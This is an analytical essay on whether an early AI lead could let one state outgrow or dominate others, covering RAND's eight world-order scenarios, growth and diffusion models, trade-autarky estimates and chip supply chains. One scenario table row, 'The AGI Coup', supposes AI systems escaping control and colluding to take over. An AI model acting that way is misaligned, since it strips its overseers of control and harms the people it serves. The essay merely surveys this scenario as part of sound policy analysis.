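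Some middle powers also control things that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues accept that the United States cannot keep such technology from its rivals without its allies' help. Ahmed and Chorev expect continued dependence on outsiders to obstruct any leader that tries to turn AI into dominance. But a state that can withhold a vital technology does not thereby gain the strength to win a war, and other states may be able to restrict its exports. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go.

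The two views disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly about independence and the other about access. A middle power could grow rich using foreign AI and still not be a great power, if a supplier could cut it off in a crisis. The effect of a cutoff would depend on the form of access. A foreign company can close an account on its servers in minutes, but it cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded, and installed chips keep working until they wear out or become obsolete. A state that relies on open models and imported chips would therefore have some years to find other suppliers, though it would fall further behind during that time.

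Nuclear weapons can also make a state a great power. Russia produces about 2 per cent of world output at market prices and 3 per cent at PPP, and it is nowhere near the AI frontier. But it has the largest stock of nuclear warheads in the world, so it is still a great power. Unless AI gives someone a way to disarm or block such a force, there will probably be more great powers than states with a frontier AI industry.

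### Eight scenarios from RAND

In a 2025 report, Pavel and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to lay out the possible world orders. They assumed that AGI is possible and would be transformative, drafted scenarios from the existing literature, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and people who study geopolitics. They chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood. The eight scenarios differ in whether several actors develop AGI or one leads, and in whether the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops.

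| Scenario | What happens | Who is on top |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI; America and its allies use it best and restrict chips | The United States, with allies |
| Cold War 2 | AGI stays expensive; America and China reach rough parity | Two states |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads to states, companies and criminals | Nobody; states are weaker |
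| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which America and China evade | Two states |
| The New '90s | Washington controls AGI and stays more than a year ahead | The United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits authoritarian rule; America turns inward | China |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape control and work together | AI systems |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action | Open |

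None of these scenarios has three or more great powers of comparable strength. Pavel and colleagues call development in the coalition scenario "multipolar" because companies in America, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but America extends its lead. The Wild Frontier spreads power most widely, though much of it goes to non-state actors. This scenario suggests that the number of great powers can't be worked out from the cost of AGI alone. If anyone can afford AGI, having it no longer sets a state apart, and its rank would depend on other things, such as energy, territory, armed forces and whether it can keep order at home.

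Pavel and colleagues classify their scenarios partly by how the United States and its adversaries fare, so a world in which India or a united Europe rises has no category of its own. Its absence isn't evidence that a multipolar world is unlikely. They mention that America and its rivals could gain together at everyone else's expense, but treat this only as part of the scenarios in which one side gains. They also warn that most of their interviewees were AI experts, whose interest in the technology may have shaped the scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, instead arranged five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. Speed affects the number of powers because slower progress gives a third or fourth state time to build power stations and factories. But if early leads compound, extra time might help the leader more.

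### States or alliances?

The count also depends on whether allies are grouped together. The United States produces about 1.5 times as much as China at market prices, but only about 0.7 times as much at PPP. If the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia are added to the American side and Russia to the Chinese side, the American group leads by 2.9 to 1 at market prices and 1.6 to 1 at PPP.

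Adding allies' output in full assumes that they would all take part. The coalition scenario depends on American allies joining controls on chip exports, and Pavel and colleagues say that diverging interests could undo it. There are already signs of divergence. The Bennett School essay accuses Washington of using its control of key infrastructure to punish governments that do not comply, and cites the US visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. It therefore makes more sense to count single states as the great powers and to treat allies as additions to their strength, discounted for the chance that they stay out.

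The EU is hard to classify because it has a common market and trade policy, and most of its members share a currency, but it has no army of its own, and a single member can block most foreign-policy decisions. Judged by who can commit forces to a war, it is still a group of middle powers, including nuclear-armed France. If it became a single power, the United States, the EU and China would hold about 42, 30 and 28 per cent of their combined output at market prices. Any two could then outweigh the third, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model, and Europe's choice of partner would matter as much as the American lead.

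## Would an early lead in AI fade or grow?

A state that leads in AI can use its best models to design better ones and spend the extra income on more chips. But its rivals can copy its discoveries, which usually costs less than making them independently. If copying keeps up with discovery, a balance among great powers could survive the arrival of AGI; otherwise, one state could come to dominate without attacking anybody.

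### When a larger economy grows faster

For the past century or so, output has grown roughly exponentially, at a fairly steady percentage each year. If two economies grow at the same percentage, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI and robots could replace this pattern with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, and the balance between them would disappear even without a violation of resource stability.

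Davidson's equation for each economy is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001.

| Year | Leader's output (growth rate) | Follower's output (growth rate) | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
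| 0 | 60 (6%) | 40 (4%) | 60% |
| 10 | 150 (15%) | 67 (7%) | 69% |
| 15 | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 (150%) | 111 (11%) | 93% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output before year 17, so real growth would have to slow down before then. If both economies stopped growing at an output of 1,500, the follower would reach that level about eight years after the leader, and the two would end up equal. Davidson accepts that limits to technology would make a lead temporary, unless the leader used it to claim something others could not copy, such as resources in space. But for the first two of the eight years before the follower caught up, the leader would have more than ten times the follower's output.

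Davidson expects growth to accelerate because AGI would let a country turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. Even with machines that build machines, growth accelerates only if the economy's doubling time falls, for example because a larger economy does more research and improves its factories faster. If a factory always takes two years to build a copy of itself, ten factories become twenty in that time and a hundred become two hundred, so large and small economies grow at the same rate.

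A large economy's advantage therefore depends on keeping its ideas at home. If the two economies in the example pooled their ideas, each would grow at a rate of k times their combined output, initially 10 per cent, and their shares would stay at 60 and 40 per cent. The leader would reach an output of 600 in year 9. If it kept its ideas to itself, it would not reach that output until year 15, but its share would have risen to 86 per cent by then. Only a government that cared a great deal about relative power would choose to wait.

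### The threshold of half of world output

Countries outside the leading economy can also trade with one another, which Davidson treats as the first serious objection to his argument. Suppose the leader has an output of 40 and three other countries have 20 each. If all four grow separately, the leader has about 90 per cent of total output by year 24. If the other three trade freely and grow as a single economy of 60, they pull away instead, and the original leader's share falls to 7 per cent by year 16. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow everyone else.

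The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise that share above half. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. This only makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter would be 200 per cent. Britain also started from a very small share, so its rise is weak evidence about a country that is already the world's largest economy. Davidson thinks China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

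A bloc could reach the threshold sooner. The United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 55 per cent of world output at market prices, but less than 40 per cent at PPP. Whether they have already passed the threshold depends on how one measures output and on whether the countries outside the bloc would cooperate with one another. Even if the bloc succeeded, its members would have to share technology, so the United States would not necessarily outgrow its allies. The result would be a dominant alliance, which could later split.

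Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country now makes everything it needs. Davidson thinks the leader might accept a temporary loss, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead.

### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that technology spreads from leaders to followers. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computation on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its outputs and train their own models on them.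 Chips and robots are no easier to protect, since anyone who buys one can take it apart.

He also expects a lot of diffusion by default, even if the United States has a big lead in AGI. AI systems would supply abundant thinking, which is worth most where there are workers, machines and raw materials to direct. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American system might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and the factories that built the next generation of them, would be in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

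Companies have strong reasons to sell and governments usually want them to, so only a determined and well-coordinated state could stop the sales. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and block any trade that helped others catch up. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, and a Chinese-led bloc could do the same to them. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would try or whether the effort would succeed.

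### How much a short lead is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow to matter. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If the leader's AI systems made progress a hundred times as fast as people do now, engineers abroad who took six months to copy a product would finish with something fifty years out of date at today's pace. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country with a lead of months might outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

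Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. Much of the disagreement was about who would have the AI. Kokotajlo imagined that followers would have nothing comparable to the leader's systems, while Davidson imagined that Germany could rent American or Chinese AI and use it to work out how American products were made.

A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about agreements to restrain AI development, helps make the dispute precise. In it, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which adds δ times the gap between the two states each year. In a simplified version, the leader advances one unit a year, the follower's own research adds half a unit, and δ is 1. The gap then settles at half a unit, which puts the follower six months behind. If all research becomes ten times as fast but δ stays at 1, the gap settles at five units.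 The follower is still six months behind, but in six months the leader now makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. If δ also rises tenfold, the gap stays at half a unit and the follower is only 18 days behind. Kokotajlo in effect expects δ to stay roughly the same, while Davidson expects it to rise too, at least for followers with good AI of their own.

Better designs also add little to a country's economic weight until they are built. A country with a quarter of the world's physical capital would have to triple it to match everyone else's, even if no other country built anything in the meantime. To do that during a six-month lead, it would have to double its capital every 3.8 months. A country with 5 per cent would have to double its capital about every six weeks. Davidson guessed that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he later thought it might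 double faster after a burst of progress in AI software.

Kokotajlo expected much faster construction, but he withdrew one of his own examples, in which Israel was six months ahead with 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much. On reflection, he thought the United States would catch up quickly. His claim about small countries therefore seems to hold only if the rival cannot use its larger stock of chips to catch up. Davidson added that a company such as ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait a few months to deal with the follower instead.

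### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, combines copying and self-reinforcement in a single model. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance, unlike a first-mover advantage, which is only a temporary head start. The term covers only economic dominance, and he does not claim that a state with such an advantage could force others to obey it.

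The model describes three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive their AI is, and the deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so it is zero when the two are equal, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 when the leader has a hundred times as much. A dot over a letter marks the change per year.

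| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| Δẋ = φ + λxΔx + βΔz̄ | The technology gap changes with a head start, with its own size, and with what the leader learns from using AI more widely |
| Δż = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)⁺ | The deployment gap changes with a head start, with the technology gap and with its own size, and a shortage of hardware holds it back |
| Δḣ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh | The hardware gap changes with a head start, with the gap in income per person (Δy), and with its own size |

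The head starts φ, ξ and ψ last between three months and two years and then fade. After that, the outcome depends on the other parameters. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close through copying and competition, and a value of −0.14 would close half of it in five years. If λx is positive, a technology lead grows faster as it gets larger, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. In the first equation, z̄ is the deployment that the available hardware can support. In the second, the small plus sign means that the term for hardware shortage counts only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap.

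A lead can grow even if λx and λz are both negative. Better technology makes AI worth using more widely, and wider use generates data and experience that improve the technology. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel, and when hardware is plentiful it overcomes copying if

βρ > λxλz.

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. The product of the λs is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead still fades but takes about seven years to halve. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is above 0.04, and the lead grows rapidly until hardware runs short.

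Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investors supply the ordinary machines and buildings that new technology makes profitable. The table shows the conditions under which λx is negative.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adjusts quickly | The lead grows if βρ > λxλz | The lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
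| Investment adjusts slowly | Same condition, but incomes diverge more slowly | No simple condition; several delayed effects can combine to make the lead grow |

A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first. But the leader also has more income, and if it spends enough of that on chips and data centres, it can deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The shortage then hurts the poorer side most. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful, it cannot prevent that growth if the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

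### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The two sides converged in about 20 per cent of runs. The leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's by year 20 in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. A longer head start had little effect on how often the sides converged, but made extreme gaps more common in runs where they did not.

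Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. In another 80, the leader pulled ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two the flywheel alone was responsible. A flywheel that starts with plenty of hardware usually uses it up as deployment grows, and the lead then needs reinvestment to keep growing.

Sytsma also simulated "full-stack denial" by the follower. Once the leader's income reaches five times its own, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into more hardware. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that this prevented.

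| Strength of denial | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |

Strong denial is less effective when progress is self-reinforcing because it lowers λx by only 0.06. A value of 0.30 would fall to 0.24, and the lead would keep growing. Without self-reinforcing progress, denial can weaken the loop enough for copying to outweigh it. With self-reinforcing progress, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, about twice as many as if it waited for a fivefold gap. A milder policy of limiting the spread of the leader's AI in other countries' markets prevented fewer than 1 per cent of hundredfold gaps with self-reinforcing progress and at most 19 per cent without it.

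The model assumes that the follower can do this. So far the main restrictions on advanced chips have come from the United States, which leads in AI. China also controls exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics, but a state with one-fifth of its rival's income might have few such means of pressure left.

### Why the shares of outcomes are not probabilities

The finding that most runs diverge depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma let it take any value between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal likelihood, and 62.5 per cent of that range is positive. In his model, any positive λx makes the lead grow, however weak the other feedbacks are, so most runs were bound to diverge.

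The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 per cent. A reader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of self-reinforcing progress, and accepts everything else in the model, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time, compared with the average of 51 per cent across Sytsma's runs.

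The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's resulting advantage survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2, and 40 per cent of draws would be positive instead of 62.5. He also seems to confuse two quantities. His calculation gives the difference between the annual growth rates of the leader's and follower's technology, but the model multiplies that number by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, so the model probably understates the value of a small lead and overstates that of a large one.

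Divergence in the model can also be mild. The runs that diverged without reaching the hundredfold mark had an average income gap of only 1.3 to 1 after twenty years. The American economy has a bigger lead over the Chinese one at market prices, and few people think this alone puts China out of contention. Sytsma measures these gaps in income per person. If the follower had four times the leader's population, as China has compared with the United States, a hundredfold gap per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output. That would still be overwhelming, but a 1.3-fold gap per person would leave the follower with the larger economy.

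Two simplifications probably exaggerate how far ahead the leader can get. The two sides do not trade goods, although Davidson expects foreign sales to be one of the main ways technology spreads. And λx stays the same however large the gap becomes, whereas in practice a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then. He presents his results as a study of mechanisms and warns against reading them as forecasts. The model is useful as such a study because it shows what one would have to measure, above all whether a technology lead helps the leader extend it.

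### How well followers have caught up

Past technologies have spread unevenly between countries. South Korea went from poverty to roughly Japan's level of income within a lifetime, but China's output per person was still only about a third of America's in 2022, and India's was about a seventh. Many countries fell further behind. Britain's output per person was an estimated five times Mali's around 1800, and it is now about 25 times as high.

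The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, and the internet arrived there only about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology has widened. An AI-driven economy depends on intensive use. Anyone with a phone can try a language model, but automating a country's factories takes a great deal of capital and electricity. Low wages also weaken the incentive to automate. A robot that costs $20,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $60,000, but loses money if the worker earns $3,000. India could therefore have access to excellent AI and still automate much later than China.

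How far a follower falls behind during a delay depends on how fast the leader is growing. If growth in the leading economy rises from 2 to 18 per cent a year and stays there, and a follower makes the same change ten years later, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows about 4.3-fold and then stays constant. If the follower is only one year late, the ratio grows by 16 per cent. If China's whole economy automated seven months after America's, which is the average lag between their AI models, the ratio would grow by about 9 per cent. But if both economies came to double every month, the same seven months would increase it 128-fold. A short lag therefore keeps the leader's gain small only if growth remains well below the speeds that Kokotajlo has in mind.

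China could also overtake the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the two economies and finds that the United States keeps a steady lead as long as AI mainly assists people. Once AI agents produce things independently, output depends more on how many agents each country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or even pass the United States. China would need enough chips to run those agents, but the result shows why a lead in today's AI need not carry over to an economy in which AI does the work.

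### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Given the RAND results, the most important unknown is whether AI progress reinforces itself, and by 2026 there was some evidence on this. AI was already doing much of the work at the companies that build it. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, the American company Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in a survey of 130 employees the typical respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic cautioned that these figures probably overstate the real gain. In a separate demonstration, it gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety on which two researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents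 came close to solving it after more than 800 hours of combined running time.

A study by METR is more informative than counts of lines of code, which are a poor measure of progress. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, describes the eleven-week evaluation, which drew on confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It estimated that AI might account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this figure uncertain. It also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions at the essential stages of training a model.

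AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose a model's capability doubles in twelve months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling requires three times as much work, it will take eighteen months, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing the research. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much work as the last, the next will take nine months, the one after that will take less than seven, and progress will keep accelerating.

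Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is compatible with METR's finding, since AI can make research nearly twice as fast without making each doubling shorter than the last. But METR also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, so the feedback could still get stronger.

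Even a self-sustaining loop would not necessarily make λx positive, because λx describes the gap between two states, and METR studied one American company. If Chinese developers get a similar boost from their own models, or from American ones they can rent or imitate, both sides could accelerate without the time lag between them growing. If AI progress did reinforce a national lead, the lag between American and Chinese models should lengthen as AI took over more of the research. The seven-month average cannot show whether this has begun, because it covers the years since 2023, most of which came before the acceleration METR measured.

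## Could a large state do without foreign trade?

A state might have to give up much of its foreign trade if it wanted to keep its technology at home or feared that a rival could cut off its supplies. What it would lose depends on why it trades. Countries trade because they differ in what they are relatively good at making and in the resources they have. Even similar countries trade, because making a product in one large plant is often cheaper than making it in several small ones, and because buyers like to choose among varieties. AI could weaken some of these reasons, but even a state whose machines make everything better than foreigners do could still gain by concentrating on the goods where its advantage is largest and importing others.

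### Why a more productive country still trades

The English economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why this conclusion is wrong. Suppose that in an hour country A can make 10 chips or 5 bolts of cloth, and country B can make 2 chips or 4 bolts. A is better at making both. But A gives up two chips for every bolt it makes, whereas B gives up only half a chip. B therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less than A does to make each bolt.

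If the two countries trade one chip for one bolt of cloth, both gain. When A moves an hour of work from cloth to chips, it makes 5 fewer bolts and 10 more chips. It can then buy 5 bolts from B for 5 chips and keep the other 5. B needs an hour and a quarter to make those 5 bolts. It could have made only 2.5 chips in that time, so it gains 2.5 chips.

Suppose AI now raises output per hour to 100 chips or 50 bolts in A, and to 20 chips or 10 bolts in B. A is five times as productive at both, but each country now gives up two chips to make a bolt, so no trade of chips for bolts would benefit both. If AI had instead raised only A's chip output, to 1,000 an hour, the gain from each bolt traded would have grown. The gains from trade depend on whether AI makes the countries' trade-offs between goods alike, and those trade-offs can still differ when one country is far ahead of the other.

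A leader's gain from trade can still become very small relative to its income. Suppose each country has 100 hours of work, and A becomes a hundred times as productive at both goods while B's productivity stays the same. B can sell at most 400 bolts, and A saves one chip on each bolt it buys instead of making. That saving of 400 chips was 40 per cent of all the chips A could make before its productivity rose, but is only 0.4 per cent afterwards. B still gets 400 chips by trading, twice as many as it could make itself. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world could therefore stop trading and lose little, though its partners would lose a lot.

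### Would AI make countries more alike?

Much of today's trade exists because wages differ. Bangladesh exports clothing mainly because its workers earn much less than workers in the countries that buy it. Identical robots running the same software would cost roughly the same anywhere, apart from differences in power prices and borrowing costs. Once robots could sew clothing cheaply, rich countries would have little reason to import it.

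AI would probably make countries more alike in labour, but they would still differ as much in geology and climate, and some of the resulting differences in natural resources would matter more. If labour became very cheap, energy and raw materials would make up a larger share of the cost of most products. A sunny country with empty land might then export aluminium, fertiliser or computing, all of which take a lot of electricity.

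Economies of scale give even identical countries a reason to trade. Suppose a new generation of chips costs $20 billion to develop, and each chip then costs $1,000 to make. If one producer supplies the whole world with 20 million chips, the average cost is $2,000. If two equal blocs each develop their own, the average cost rises to $3,000. But if demand grows twentyfold and development costs stay the same, the split raises the average cost only from $1,050 to $1,100. Fast growth could therefore make self-sufficiency cheaper for a large state, unless development costs grew just as fast.

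Variety is probably the easiest benefit of trade to give up. Germany, Japan and the United States all make cars and sell them to one another because buyers want different models. AI designers and flexible factories could supply more of that variety at home, and a state facing a serious rival could live with fewer models anyway.

### What trade is worth to a large economy

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a broad class of trade models two numbers are enough to work out what a country would lose under autarky. One is λ, the share of its spending that goes to home-produced goods. The other is the trade elasticity ε, which measures how readily buyers switch away from imports when importing becomes more expensive. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports relative to home goods by about 5 per cent.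 With ε written as a positive number, the share of income lost is

1 − λ^(1/ε)

In 2000, imports made up 7 per cent of American spending, so the domestic share, λ, was 0.93. Arkolakis and colleagues used estimates of the trade elasticity, ε, from 5 to 10, which imply that ending all foreign trade would have reduced American income by 0.7 to 1.4 per cent.

The import share in this formula is a share of gross output, which includes firms' sales of parts and materials to one another, so it is lower than the more familiar ratio of imports to GDP. The table applies the formula to rounded estimates for 2024. The gross-output figures are rough, especially India's.

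| | Imports as share of GDP | Imports as share of gross output | Loss under autarky |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 8% | 0.8–1.7% of income |
| China | 17% | 6% | 0.6–1.2% of income |
| India | 24% | 12% | 1.3–2.5% of income |

On these figures, any of the three could give up foreign trade and lose about as much as in a mild recession, although the loss would recur every year. China would lose least, which is surprising because it cannot make the most advanced chips.

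Two countries that once gave up nearly all foreign trade lost more than this, but neither loss was ruinous. The United States banned almost all foreign trade between 1807 and 1809, and the economist Douglas Irwin estimated the cost at about 5 per cent of national output. Japan was closed to nearly all trade until the 1850s, and Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated that it gained at most 8 or 9 per cent of its output by opening. Both were mainly farming economies, though, and neither relied on an import as hard to replace as an advanced chip.

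### The imports that are hardest to replace

A single trade elasticity does not distinguish imports that a country can easily replace from those it cannot. Ossa (2012), in *Why Trade Matters After All*, argued that this makes the standard estimates much too low. Suppose a country divides its spending equally between two industries and imports 10 per cent of what it uses in each. If the elasticities are 9 and 1, their average is 5, and the standard formula puts the loss from ending trade at 2.1 per cent, whereas calculating with each industry's own elasticity gives 5.7 per cent. If the elasticities are 9.9 and 0.1, the average is still 5, but the loss is about 41 per cent, almost all of it from the industry whose imports are nearly irreplaceable.

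Ossa estimated elasticities for 251 traded industries and applied them to the trade of the world's largest economies in 2007. He reports how much each country gained by moving from autarky to its actual level of trade. The table converts these gains into the share of actual income each country would lose by returning to autarky.

| | Loss with one average elasticity | Loss with separate elasticities |
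|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| China | 12.1% | 23.5% |
| India | 10.1% | 17.3% |

Even the losses in the middle column are several times those from the simpler formula, because Ossa uses a lower average elasticity, about 2.9, and accounts for imported parts. If an imported bearing becomes more expensive, so do the machine that contains it and everything the machine makes. These chains are longer in China than in the United States, so China loses about twice as much, although the two countries spent similar shares of their money at home.

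On average across countries, the most important tenth of industries accounts for about 90 per cent of the gains from trade, measured in logarithms. A state preparing for autarky could therefore concentrate on a small part of its economy, though that part tends to contain the goods it finds hardest to make.

The estimates are a poor guide to which goods those are. They imply that one country's lace and ribbons are harder to replace with another's than its crude oil is, and that aircraft are among the easiest goods to substitute. This makes some sense when a buyer switches from one seller to another, since a refinery can often replace Saudi oil with Norwegian. Under autarky, however, a country loses all its foreign sellers at once. Fally and Sayre (2018), in *Commodity Trade Matters*, found that ignoring the special features of raw materials leads to a large underestimate of the gains from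 trade. Raw materials make up only about 16 per cent of world trade, but every production process uses them, and buyers cannot easily use less when prices rise.

The estimated loss also depends on how finely one divides the economy. Ossa's estimate of the American loss falls from 11.9 to 8.2 per cent with 28 broad traded industries instead of 251. Even his finer classification puts the chips that run frontier AI in the same category as ordinary diodes and transistors. A still finer classification might give a larger loss, so 11.9 per cent is not an upper limit.

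### What robots could not supply

Robots cannot mine ore that a country does not have. China imports about 70 per cent of its crude oil and about 80 per cent of its iron ore, and India imports nearly 90 per cent of its oil. The United States produces more oil than any other country but imports all or nearly all of its manganese and natural graphite. Cheap machine labour would make poorer deposits and more recycling worthwhile, and AI might find substitutes for some materials. A country could then overcome many shortages by paying more. If it had no usable deposit and no substitute, it would still have to import the material or use its stockpiles.

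Imported energy is easier to replace, because a country can produce much of its own with equipment that lasts. A refinery uses up a tanker of oil within days, whereas a solar panel produces power for 25 years or more. A state that runs its transport and factories on electricity generated at home is much less exposed to a blockade, even if it imported the equipment. China already generates most of its electricity from its own coal, water, wind and sunlight.

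Land is a tighter limit for China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's people and less than a tenth of its arable land. Farm robots could raise yields, and indoor farming could replace some land with electricity, though so far it mostly grows vegetables. In March 2022, Xi Jinping, worried about China's reliance on Ukrainian crops, argued that the country could not count on world markets for its food (Campanella 2023, *Economic Self-Reliance in a Leaderless World*).

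Advanced chips are also hard to replace, but the obstacle is knowledge, which AI might help to supply. Making them takes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and factories that can perform hundreds of further steps with very few faults. Much of the skill belongs to particular engineers and suppliers, and no one has written all of it down. A country with good AI and enough existing chips to run it might rediscover that skill much faster than people could. It would still have to build, test and fix the machines, and nobody knows how much AI would shorten those stages.

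### Chips and rare earths in 2026

Neither the United States nor China could produce everything its AI industry needed in 2026. Späth cites an estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 per cent of the most advanced chips, with most of the rest coming from South Korea. The estimate rests on work from 2021 and 2024, so it may be out of date. The United States designs most of these chips and has offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding to build factories in Arizona. Taiwan has kept the most advanced production at home, partly because countries that depend on its factories have more reason to oppose a Chinese takeover.

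American export controls aim to keep China from buying the best chips or the machines that make them. In 2022 Washington banned sales of high-performance chips and pressed the Netherlands to refuse export licences for ASML's best lithography machines. Späth reports that the controls have since widened to tools, spare parts and single components. In May 2026 American lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow the controls. The outcome matters greatly to ASML because China was its largest market in 2025.

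China has responded by trying to replace each foreign step with a domestic one. Its chipmakers print finer circuits by combining several older machines, which is less reliable and more expensive, but the state can cover the extra cost. Since late 2025, chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for any new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Former ASML engineers in a Shenzhen laboratory have built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. According to Späth, it was unclear in June 2026 whether the prototype fully worked. Even a working prototype would need more development before a factory could run it day and night.

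Campanella notes that China's official target was for domestic suppliers to meet 70 per cent of the country's demand for semiconductors by 2025. Outside estimates put the actual share well below that. Most of the shortfall in volume is in ordinary chips, which China can buy from many sellers. Its ability to train a frontier model depends much more on the smaller number of chips it cannot buy freely, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of that ability.

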